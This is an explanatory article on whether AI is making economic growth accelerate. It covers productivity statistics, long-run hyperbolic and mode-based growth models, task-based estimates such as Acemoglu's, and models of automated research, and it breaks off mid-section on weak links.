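# Is AI making economic growth accelerate? The evidence for and against

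## What it would mean for growth to accelerate

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. In the United States, output per hour of work has grown an average of 2.2% a year since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Some economists and technologists think artificial intelligence has begun to raise such growth rates, or will soon make them climb year after year. Others see an investment boom, an ordinary cyclical upswing, or a pattern that depends on which data people choose to plot.

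METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, tracks the length of task that an AI agent can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In January 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or grown nearly sevenfold each year (METR, 2026). The research group Epoch AI keeps an index of AI capability, and the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. For models without that ability, the pace was 6 points a year.

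Spending has risen steeply too. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX expect to spend up to $828 billion on capital projects in 2026, not far short of the roughly $1 trillion that the US is spending on defence. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts spending by the first four alone at over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Not all of that is for AI (Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion), but most of the increase probably is. But the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expects world output to grow by an unremarkable 3.2% in 2026, according to *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (Xinhua, 2026).

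There is no contradiction here, because a capability score doesn't measure economic output. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that they are self-contained, and that a computer can score them. Most jobs are messier and involve other people, so an AI agent that can handle eight-hour tasks of this sort can't necessarily do a given employee's eight-hour day of work. The debate is about how much of the capability reaches the economy, and when.

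That argument often treats three claims as one. The first is that spending on AI is raising demand now, because companies are buying chips and building data centres. Statisticians count those purchases as output however useful the AI turns out to be. The second is that AI is starting a productivity boom like that of 1995–2004, when American firms learned to use computers and the internet. The third and strongest is that AI will make the growth rate itself keep rising, so that each year's growth is faster than the last, a path called the accelerationist curve. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two. Distinguishing them requires a few concepts from growth statistics.

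### Reading a growth figure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a period. Statisticians can calculate it by adding up spending: household consumption, investment, government purchases, and exports minus imports. A new data centre counts as investment in the period when builders do the work.

Nominal GDP values output at current prices. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes using a price index called a deflator. If spending rises by 7% in a year and prices rise by 4%, real output has grown by about 3%. The distinction matters for AI because many of the striking figures are nominal. If a company pays twice as much for the same memory chip, its nominal investment in memory doubles but its real investment doesn't change. "Growth" without qualification means growth in real output.

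American agencies publish quarterly growth at an annualised rate, the growth that would result if the quarter's pace continued for a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put annualised growth in output per hour at 4.9% for the third quarter of 2026, the highest figure since 2020. Output per hour actually rose about 1.2% in the quarter. It rose 2.4% from the same quarter a year earlier, which is a better guide to the trend.

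Annualising magnifies errors as well as growth. The bureau first estimated 3.6% for that quarter, then raised the figure to 4.9% after a large upward revision to GDP (Mutikani, 2026, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*). Without annualising, the estimate rose by about a third of a percentage point. The previous quarter's annualised rate was only 2.1%. A single figure of this kind is not enough to show whether growth has accelerated.

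### Where growth comes from

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, so output grows at roughly the growth rate of productivity plus the growth rate of hours. In Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, output in the US nonfarm business sector grew by 2.7% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, with productivity contributing 2.3 percentage points and hours 0.4. Productivity growth can therefore speed up without GDP growth doing so. If a firm uses AI to produce the same output with fewer people, and the workers it lets go find no other work, output per hour rises while total output stays the same.

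Workers also produce more per hour when they have more equipment, and economists want to separate that from better ways of using what is there. They do it with an identity called growth accounting:

*growth of output = growth of TFP + (capital share × growth of capital) + (labour share × growth of labour)*

The capital share is the fraction of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and the labour share is the fraction that goes to workers, so the two add up to one. TFP, or total factor productivity, is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Economists can't observe it directly, so they measure the other terms and treat whatever growth is left over as growth in TFP. That remainder includes the effects of better technology and management, but also any errors in measuring the other terms.

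Subtracting the growth of hours from both sides gives the version for labour productivity:

*growth of output per hour = growth of TFP + (capital share × growth of capital per hour)*

The second term makes it easy to confuse an investment boom with a technological one. American workers in the nonfarm business sector received 52.7% of its output as pay in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. If the remaining 47.3% is treated as a rough capital share, each extra percentage point of growth in capital per hour adds nearly half a point to labour productivity growth. Labour productivity growth could therefore rise from 1.5% to 2.2% a year with no change in TFP growth, provided capital per hour grew about 1.5 points faster than before. Even investment in servers that sat idle would have this effect for a while, if other output held up.

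AI can affect any term in the identity. Building data centres adds to capital, a better way of handling insurance claims raises TFP, and a hiring freeze reduces hours. The identity divides growth among these terms but does not show what caused the change in any of them.

### A higher rate and a rising rate

*Understanding AI and Productivity*, an August 2026 paper by the University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, calculates what a decade of faster productivity growth would add to output. US labour productivity, or output per hour, grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since the middle of 2022. If the faster pace lasted for ten years, output per hour that started at 100 would reach about 124, which is 7% more than the 116 it would reach at the old pace.

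Seven per cent of a country's output is a lot of money, but it comes from a rate that rose once, from 1.5% to 2.2%, and then stayed there. On the accelerationist curve, the rate would keep rising. To illustrate this, the last row of the table below adds another 0.7 points every year, though nobody has forecast that increment.

| Growth of output per hour | Level after 10 years | Level after 20 years | Growth rate in year 20 |
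|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% a year throughout | 116 | 135 | 1.5% |
| 2.2% for ten years, then 1.5% again | 124 | 144 | 1.5% |
| 2.2% a year throughout | 124 | 155 | 2.2% |
| 2.2% in year 1, then 0.7 points more each year | 168 | 538 | 15.5% |

Economists call the second row a level effect. The technology makes the economy permanently 7% richer than it would otherwise have been, but growth returns to its old rate. The third row is a growth effect, a lasting rise in the growth rate, so the gap between the economy and what it would have been without the technology keeps widening. If the one-time gain in the second row is spread over a decade while firms adopt the technology, the two effects produce identical statistics for those ten years. The bottom row diverges from the others much sooner, with growth of 2.9% in the second year and 5% by the fifth.

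### What each claim predicts

If AI spending is only lifting demand, GDP grows faster only while that spending keeps increasing. If the big technology companies invest as much in 2027 as in 2026, in real terms, their investment will add nothing directly to growth in 2027, and a cut would subtract from it. Fitzgerald thinks four of them are likely to invest $1 trillion in 2027, so their spending may not level off soon. TFP need not change, although it can appear to rise when firms work their existing staff and machines harder. The spending should also put upward pressure on prices, because data centres compete with everyone else for electricity, chips and electricians before they have made anything cheaper.

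Officials at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, find this part of the story the easiest to believe. In the St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, the bank's president points to data-centre construction, demand for power and memory chips, and share prices that make households feel rich enough to spend, but calls the evidence for a lasting rise in productivity growth inconclusive. Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026) reports similar views among several colleagues. By early December forecasters expected the Fed to raise its benchmark interest rate to between 4.00% and 4.25%, Mutikani reported. That fits a demand boom, but energy has also become more expensive in 2026, and an energy shock raises prices with or without AI.

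In a productivity boom, by contrast, output per hour and TFP would grow faster across many industries for perhaps a decade, and continue to do so after investment levelled off. Syverson writes, in a paper for the Economic Innovation Group, that labour productivity grew by nearly 3% a year in 1995–2004, and that earlier general-purpose technologies (those used across most of the economy, such as electricity) added 1 to 1.5 points to annual productivity growth for a decade or two. The OECD estimates that AI would add a smaller 0.2 to 0.6 points a year if firms come to use it more widely and intensively, according to Xinhua. Measured productivity might not rise even that much in the early years, because statisticians do not count firms' investment in training and reorganisation as output. This effect is known as the "productivity J-curve".

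A productivity boom puts downward pressure on prices, unlike a spending boom. When output per hour rises faster than hourly pay, the labour cost of each unit of output falls, as it did at an annualised rate of 2.0% in the third quarter of 2026. Firms can then hold prices down without squeezing their profits. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, has used this supply-side argument to make a case for low interest rates, according to Axios. The timing complicates his case, because companies invest and shareholders spend in anticipation of gains that have yet to arrive. A real productivity boom might well begin, therefore, with the same upward pressure on prices as a spending boom. Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, said in a speech that the Federal Reserve (2026) published in February that AI investment may have raised the neutral interest rate, the one that keeps the economy at full employment with stable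 inflation, and that this could reverse once the productivity gains are more fully realised.

On the accelerationist curve, growth in GDP and productivity would keep rising instead of settling at 3% or any other rate. The usual reasoning is that AI takes over a growing share of production and research, including research on AI, so a larger economy can fund faster progress. In the extreme version, hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. In the Economic Innovation Group paper, Syverson says that some enthusiasts expect AI to add 5 to 10 percentage points to annual productivity growth, and that no whole economy has ever recorded such an increase. Output per hour doubles in a little over seven years at 10% annual growth, compared with 32 years at 2.2%. But even a jump to 10% would not be enough to meet the accelerationist claim, which requires the growth rate to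 keep rising.

The effect on prices in that case is harder to predict, because the general price level depends on the central bank as well as on technology. But whatever AI can produce should become very cheap relative to land, energy and the work that only people can do. Real interest rates should also rise, since people who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save today.

### Two questions for the evidence

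Two questions therefore apply to any piece of evidence: has the growth rate risen, and is AI the cause?

Whether growth has picked up depends largely on the baseline. US labour productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and an average of 2.2% since 1947. The recent rise could equally be an acceleration or a return to normal after an unusually poor decade. Neither comparison is much help in testing the accelerationist claim that the growth rate keeps rising. Showing that would take a series of growth rates, each higher than the last, over a period long enough for the effects of recessions and recoveries to average out.

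The timing of the American pickup counts somewhat against AI as the cause. Syverson notes in the Economic Innovation Group paper that the pickup began when AI investment was still small relative to the economy, and around the time workers were changing jobs and founding businesses at unusual rates after the pandemic. He does not rule AI out, because it could have started contributing later to an acceleration that something else began. The longer the acceleration lasts, the more plausible he finds it that AI is an important driver.

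It is harder to know what would have happened without AI. Some of the money and electricity now going into data centres would have gone into something else. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that heavy borrowing by the technology companies could raise the cost of capital for other businesses, in which case AI's net contribution to growth is smaller than construction spending suggests. AI's contribution could also be larger than it appears. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) describes a world economy in which war is holding back energy importers and vulnerable countries while demand for AI lifts those that supply the technology. World growth of about 3% could then hide a contribution from AI, without which growth would have been lower.

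## The long record of world output

Over the past twelve thousand years, the world economy's growth rate has risen from almost zero to several per cent a year. People who expect AI to make growth accelerate often start from this record, because it suggests that growth normally accelerates over the long run and that the steady growth of recent decades is an exception. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, puts world output at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC and $73.6 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars. The table gives the average growth rates implied by his figures.

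| Period | Growth of world output | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.04% a year | about 1,800 years |
| AD 1 to 1820 | 0.12% a year | about 560 years |
| 1820 to 2000 | 2.2% a year | about 32 years |
| 2000 to 2019 | 3.7% a year | 19 years |

World output has grown faster than exponentially. Under exponential growth, the rate would be the same in every row. People dispute whether the record forms a single curve that is still bending upward, and whether the early figures are good enough to tell.

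### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains the acceleration by a feedback loop between people and ideas. Any number of people can use the same idea, such as the design of a plough, and inventing it takes the same work whether a thousand people use it or a billion. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a world with twice as many people produces twice as many inventions, and technology advances twice as fast. For most of history, better technology led to larger populations rather than lasting gains in income, because populations grew until incomes fell back to near subsistence. Population therefore grew in step with technology. Together, these two effects imply that the growth rate of population should be proportional to population itself.

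Kremer tested this using 37 estimates of world population, starting a million years ago, and the population growth rate that followed each one. Annual growth was about 0.52 percentage points faster for each additional billion people, and the fitted line put growth close to zero at zero population, as the theory requires. Population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when Kremer gave more weight to the longer periods.

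He also found a natural experiment in the end of the ice age, when rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from one another. Larger regions started with more people, so they should have invented more, and by 1500 the ranking by technology did match the ranking by land area. The odds of that happening by chance are 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 if one adds tiny Flinders Island, whose last inhabitants died out about four thousand years after the sea isolated them. This evidence has the advantage of not depending on estimates of ancient growth rates. But five regions make a very small sample, and they differed in climate, crops and animals as well as size.

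### From a rising rate to infinity

A short equation covers Kremer's theory and most of its successors:

*dA/dt = kA^r*

Here *A* is the size of the thing that grows (population, output or technology), *dA/dt* is the amount it gains per unit of time, and *k* is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *kA^(r−1)*. If *r* = 1, the growth rate is always *k* and growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, the growth rate falls as *A* gets larger. If *r* is above 1, the growth rate rises with *A*, and the solution is a hyperbola:

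*A(t) = [(r − 1) k (t\* − t)]^(−1/(r−1))*

As *t* approaches the date *t\**, the expression in square brackets shrinks to zero and *A* goes to infinity. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Kremer's simple model has *r* = 2, but any value above 1 leads to a singularity. The growth rate equals 1 / ((*r* − 1) × years remaining until *t\**), so with *r* = 2, a growth rate of 5% a year means the singularity is 20 years away.

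The philosopher Toby Ord discusses a case that shows how infinitely many doublings can fit into a finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes it from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that AI researchers design computer chips and also run on them, and that they need two years to double the chips' speed. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

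*2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years*

After ten doublings the chips are 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and the infinitely many remaining doublings would all have to happen in about the last day and a half of the four years.

Ord's main point is that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. One example is *dA/dt = A log A*, which produces a double exponential, so *A* overtakes every exponential curve but is finite at every date. That equation is a rather special case. A more practical reason is that each round of a feedback loop takes time. Engineers have to design, train and deploy an AI system before it can help to build the next one, and if this never takes less than, say, a month, at most twelve rounds fit into a year. Twelve finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one, however large they are. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the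 month after could continue in that pattern forever without a singularity.

Ord writes about the capability of AI systems, but the same mathematics applies to output. The accelerationist claim requires only that the growth rate keep rising, so the impossibility of infinite output doesn't refute it.

### One curve or several jumps

Roodman, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), fitted a hyperbolic growth model to world output since 10,000 BC. In his model the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, a constant rate of depreciation and random shocks. Shocks have lasting effects. For example, a plague that shrinks the economy also slows the growth that follows. Roodman estimates that the growth rate rises with output to the power 0.55 (standard error 0.05), which corresponds to *r* = 1.55 in the equation above.

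He then simulated 10,000 alternative histories from the same starting point. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, which is a good fit for a model with four parameters. In simulations starting from 2019, the median path reached infinity in 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way, and the chance of never reaching it was about 1 in 10^69. That probability holds only if the model is correct. With other choices of data, the median date ranged from 2041 to 2060.

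Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite. His plain-language account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), treats the infinity as a sign that the model leaves out something that will start to matter. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, the model produced a collapse instead of an explosion. He concludes that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that output could plunge as well as soar.

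The economist Robin Hanson reads nearly the same history as a few long periods of steady growth with abrupt changes between them. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) uses DeLong's (1998) series of world output, with newer population estimates for prehistory. Its model combines three exponentials, for a hunting economy that doubled every 224,000 years, a farming economy that doubled every 909 years and an industrial economy that doubles every 6.3 years. The model fits the 54 data points with an average error of 1.7%, while the best-fitting hyperbola has an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. Hanson's model should fit better, though, because it has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has three.

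Each of Hanson's modes grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If the next jump is similar in size, the world economy will double every one to three weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would be 67 million times larger after a year. His dates for the jump range from 1976 to 2120, depending on what he assumes the modes have in common. A later version that Econlib (2004) quotes puts it within about seventy years. Hanson extrapolates from two earlier transitions, or three if one counts the evolution of large brains as a growth mode. He writes that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

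The model also predicts that the industrial mode would overtake the farming mode in 2020, when the world economy would be growing by about 5.5% a year, on its way to more than 11%. Actual growth has been closer to 3%. DeLong's figures include an allowance for quality improvements that official statistics miss, but this adds only about 0.7 points a year.

Roodman's curve implies that growth should already be climbing. In Hanson's account, a new growth mode begins in a small part of the economy and barely affects total output until shortly before it takes over, so ordinary growth this year is little evidence of whether a jump is coming.

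### How good are the early figures?

Nobody measured world output before modern times. Roodman calculated output in 10,000 BC by multiplying an estimated population of four million by an assumed subsistence income of $400 a year. For AD 1 to 1500, he has the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of average income at only three dates, and he fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income per person falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think European incomes rose after the Black Death killed a third of the population. DeLong had income figures only from 1820 onward and inferred the earlier ones from population growth.

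Before 1500, then, the output series is mostly a population series in different units. Kremer, DeLong and Roodman all rely on the same 1978 atlas of population history for most of the period, and Hanson relies on DeLong. So the four studies' agreement that growth accelerated is much weaker evidence than it would be if they had used independent data sets.

The errors in the early figures could be large. Roodman assumes margins of error of 100% either way for 10,000 BC, 75% for AD 1 and 25% for 1700. When he raised or lowered all the early figures together, in proportion to this uncertainty, the projected date of the singularity stayed between 2043 and 2050. Kremer argues that random errors should hide the link between large populations and fast growth instead of creating it. If the estimate for some year is too low, growth after that year will look too fast, so a small population will seem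 to go with rapid growth, the opposite of what his theory predicts.

The overall acceleration is too large for bad data to explain. In Kremer's figures, population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year over the next ten thousand years and by 0.073% a year from AD 1 to 1600. The data can't show the shape of the acceleration between those dates.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, bases his critique of the hyperbolic view on this weakness. He argues that Kremer's regression shows little more than that population grew faster in modern times than before. Kremer's table largely supports this, where no growth rate before 1700 is above 0.25% a year and all eight from 1900 onwards are above 0.8%. A line through these two clusters slopes upward whether growth rose smoothly or jumped once, around the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel also points to radiocarbon evidence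 that farming set off separate accelerations in different regions, which looks more like a series of local events than a single worldwide curve. He thinks growth before industry most likely followed no simple pattern and stayed below some low ceiling.

Statistical tests give this some support. Kremer found no break in 1800 when he used his full sample, but he could find one when he left out the data after 1960. When Roodman fitted his model to data up to 1700 and used it to predict output in 1820, actual output was at the 95th percentile of the predictions. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the model by then included the earlier surge. Roodman takes the three results together as a strong sign that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. On the other hand, Garfinkel argues mostly against the claim that growth is proportional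 to size (*r* = 2), and rejecting that claim doesn't rule out a weaker effect like Roodman's.

Some economists doubt that productivity growth is even exponential. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) finds that total factor productivity (TFP) rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage, although over the distant past that amount changed from one era to another. If TFP starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% in the first year but by only 1% a year once it has reached 200. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) compared the two patterns across countries and periods, and the evidence favoured the additive one even when the analysis began by assuming that it was unlikely. TFP is only one part of output growth, so these findings don't contradict the table above. They suggest that growth rates tend to drift down between changes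 in the yearly amount, whereas a hyperbola implies that growth rates rise.

Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* observes that if industry was a new growth mode, a still faster mode might follow. But if growth changed through such breaks, the historical record would offer no curve to extend, and we would have no good way to predict when the next mode would begin.

### The slowdown since the 1960s

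In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population estimates and predicted, apparently as a joke, that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman notes that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. The average number of children per woman fell from five in the early 1950s to about two and a half in the late 2010s. Kremer's fitted line implies that a world of nearly eight billion people should have been growing by about 4% a year in 2020, four times the actual rate.

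Kremer had expected such a slowdown and gave no date for a singularity. In his full model, technology eventually advances too fast for population to keep up, so incomes rise, and above a certain income people have fewer children. Population growth then falls because people are rich, not because of wars and plagues, which had interrupted it before.

Growth in world output has also slowed, from about 5% a year in the 1960s to the 3.2% that the OECD expects for 2026. Some of the recent growth comes from countries such as China catching up with richer ones, which they can do only once. Growth at the technological frontier shows little sign of accelerating. Output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820.

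All this casts doubt on the projected date of 2047. On a smooth curve with *r* = 1.55 that reaches infinity in that year, world output would have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019 and by almost 9% in 2026. The projected date has also moved later as data were added. When Roodman used only the data up to 2000, the median date for the singularity was 2031, sixteen years earlier than with data up to 2019. With DeLong's income estimates and data up to 2000, it was 2022.

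Roodman accepts that recent growth has been slower than his model predicts, but he doesn't think this settles the matter. He points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that half a century is short compared with twelve thousand years. He also argues that economists lack a good theory of why growth at the frontier has been so steady. Standard models produce steady growth because technology or population grows at a fixed rate set outside the model. These are fair points, but they show only that acceleration might resume, not that it is likely to in any particular decade.

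### AI in place of people

The best reason to think the acceleration might resume soon is that AI could restore the broken link in Kremer's loop. For most of history, more output led to more people, more people led to more ideas, and more ideas led to more output. The first link broke because higher incomes no longer lead to more children in rich societies. If AI systems could do the work of researchers, however, companies could expand research by spending income on chips, without waiting twenty years for a new generation to grow up, and more output would again lead to more ideas.

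Roodman explains why this would speed growth up. If the number of workers, machines and buildings doubles, output doubles. If technology doubles as well, output quadruples, which leaves far more to invest in the next round. He considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* makes a similar case, and adds that even someone who trusts no model should give explosive growth some probability, because growth has sped up so much before.

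Given this reply, the historical record supports the claim that growth could accelerate again if machines can stand in for researchers, rather than a forecast that growth will explode around 2047 whatever happens. History can't test that condition because no earlier economy had such machines. The strength of the loop would also depend on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, a central question for models of automated research.

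Even if the feedback loop were repaired, world output might not return to hyperbolic growth. Ord thinks it plausible that automation would shorten each round of AI development for a while, raising the growth rate of AI capability, until some step such as building chips or training a model could not get any faster. Capability would then grow exponentially at a new, higher rate and eventually level off as it approached some limit. If output followed the same path, its growth rate would rise for a time and then stop rising, much as it did after the Industrial Revolution.

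## What growth models predict, and the forecasts built on them

Forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from about 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Forecasters at both ends think today's AI is useful, and most start from similar economic models. The lowest forecasts count the existing tasks that AI will make cheaper. The highest also assume that AI can do research or take over nearly all work, so that each gain helps fund or produce the next. Some economists accept this feedback loop but expect the tasks that still need people to limit it for decades.

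### Counting tasks and savings

The best-known low forecast comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper he first circulated in 2024, estimates the effect of AI over ten years by multiplying three numbers:

*gain in TFP = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those that are profitable to automate × average cost saving*

For the first, he uses an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the US economy, weighted by its value. For the second he takes 23%, from a study of when computer vision is cheap enough to replace workers. For the third, he averages two experiments, on writing and customer support, and gets a 27% saving in labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by 14.4%. That gives:

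*0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066*

After ten years, TFP would be 0.66% higher than without AI, a gain of less than 0.07 percentage points a year. (AI Frontiers quotes 0.71%, the figure in an earlier draft.) Acemoglu then lowers the estimate to 0.53%, because he expects smaller savings on tasks that have no clear measure of success, such as diagnosing a patient's cough.

The multiplication relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. If an economy already uses its workers and machines efficiently and one activity becomes slightly more productive, TFP in the whole economy rises by the size of that improvement times the activity's share of GDP. For example, if delivering parcels accounts for 4% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.4%. Firms will also rearrange their work to take advantage of cheaper deliveries, but they gain little extra from this if their work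 was already well arranged and the change in costs is small. An economist can therefore estimate the total gain without knowing how the other parts of the economy are connected.

The theorem is exact only for small improvements. It also takes the list of activities as given, so it can't cover products that don't exist yet or a change in how fast people invent them.

All three inputs date from an early stage of the technology. The 20% reflects what researchers in 2023 thought language models could help with. METR's estimates showed that AI agents can now finish far longer software tasks alone, so the share of tasks AI can help with is probably larger, at least for office work. The 23% looks even less reliable, because it comes from a study of systems that a firm would build for one visual task at a time. A firm can rent the same language model for thousands of tasks and share the development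 cost with every other customer. The 27% could be too low, because the experiments tested assistants that helped a person with a task, and an agent that completes the task should save more. It could also be too high, because the researchers chose tasks that suited AI.

The formula multiplies its three inputs, so errors in them compound. If each input were twice as large, the gain would be eight times as large, or 5.3% over ten years, which is about half a point a year. In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the same formula with different empirical choices and got 0.7 points a year (Jones and Tonetti, 2026, *Past Automation and Future A.I*), about ten times the original estimate.

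Larger inputs still raise only the level of output, not its long-run growth rate, because the gains stop once firms have automated whatever is worth automating. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects mainly to this feature, because Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's macroeconomic effects but dismisses the effect on research in a single sentence. It argues that productivity growth could double if AI merely led more fields to rely on computing power for their discoveries. That outcome is uncertain, but Acemoglu's calculation can't be evidence against it because it leaves out research.

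### Models in which AI produces ideas

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out what happens when machines take over research in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). A simple version of their argument needs two equations, one for output and one for technology:

*Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)*

*dA/dt = K^β × A^φ*

Output *Y* depends on technology *A*, capital *K* (which includes computers running AI) and labour *L*, which stays constant. The exponent *α* measures capital's share of the work of producing goods, and *β* measures its share of the work of research. The exponent *φ* describes how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. If ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, *φ* is low or negative.

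Suppose technology improves by 1%. Output rises, people invest part of the extra income, and capital eventually grows by 1/(1 − *α*) per cent. The additional capital raises research output by *β*/(1 − *α*) per cent. Meanwhile, because ideas have become harder to find, keeping technology growing at the same rate now takes (1 − *φ*) per cent more research. Growth therefore speeds up without limit if

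*β / (1 − α) > 1 − φ*

and slows down if the inequality points the other way. When it holds, the model produces the hyperbolic growth that Roodman fitted to the historical record.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the right-hand side is about 3 for the US economy, which means that each doubling of technology makes the same growth rate eight times as hard to sustain. If AI takes over research completely, so that *β* = 1, but capital's share in producing goods is still one-third, the left-hand side is only 1.5. Growth then jumps when AI takes over research, but later fades. For growth to explode, capital's share in producing goods would also have to exceed two-thirds.

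These equations assume that capital can substitute for people fairly easily. If it can't, extra capital helps less and less, and the condition becomes stricter. According to Jones and Tonetti, the 2019 paper finds that explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

Very fast growth doesn't strictly require automated research. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), rank all human tasks by complexity and let AI climb the ranking over time. If there is always more complex work that only people can do, labour never becomes unnecessary. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, AI eventually reaches it, and after that the economy can expand simply by building more machines:

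*growth = share of output invested × yearly output per unit of capital − depreciation*

For example, if the economy invests a quarter of its output, each machine produces its own cost in a year and 5% of machines wear out annually, growth is 20% a year. That rate is high but steady. For it to keep rising, productivity has to keep improving too, which is why Korinek and Suh also consider automating innovation. Korinek's scenarios reach 18% a year, according to AI Frontiers. This is closer to 250 times Acemoglu's figure than the 25 times AI Frontiers reports, because Acemoglu's 0.71% is a total for ten years.

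Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) model, published in 2025, adds the AI industry itself, so it calculates AI progress instead of taking it as given. Investors pay for chips and for research into better software. More computing power and better software let AI perform a larger share of tasks, and the same chips run the AI workers that perform them. This raises output, which funds more chips. GATE has no simple condition for explosive growth, but roughly, computing power must pass the level at which AI can do most tasks, and the industry must be able to build chips fast enough for the AI workforce to multiply. The results therefore depend heavily on how much computing power is assumed to be needed to automate most work, and nobody knows the true amount. Researchers at Epoch have used 30% a year as their threshold for explosive growth, about ten times the recent growth rate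 of world output.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a feedback loop among several research sectors, in which progress in one speeds up progress in others. For instance, better AI software can speed up chip design, and better chips can speed up software research. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth in the model becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

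The two feedback loops can together accelerate progress even if neither could alone. Suppose that doubling the research effort on AI software yields only 0.7 doublings in software quality. If better software is the only thing that feeds back into research, each doubling takes longer than the last. But if better software also raises output and leads to better chips, and the additional computing power yields another 0.4 doublings, the total is 1.1 and each doubling comes sooner than the last. In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

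The six years start when software research no longer needs people, and the result doesn't predict when that will happen. It also depends on AI making research more productive. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes how this could fail. In its model, AI makes it easier for every firm to combine ideas from distant fields, so competitors replace each invention sooner, which reduces the reward for ambitious ones. Past a certain level of automation, firms may turn to safer, more incremental projects. Knowledge can still grow faster because discoveries come more often, but growth slows if the projects become too incremental. The paper also cites a study of natural science papers from 1980 to 2025, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. Scientists who publish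 more may also adopt new tools sooner, so AI may not be the cause of their higher output.

### Weak links

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the main reason to expect these loops to work slowly. Jones, a Stanford economist who co-wrote the 2019 paper, argues that the slowest-improving tasks, which economists call weak links, limit total output, so growth won't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of them. The idea comes partly from Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

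Computers are Jones's favourite example. A desktop machine now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. The US economy kept growing at about 2% a year as computers improved. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) points out that someone in 1970 who knew how much computers would improve might well have expected most workers to become obsolete.

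Jones and Tonetti put weak links into a formula. With two tasks, it is:

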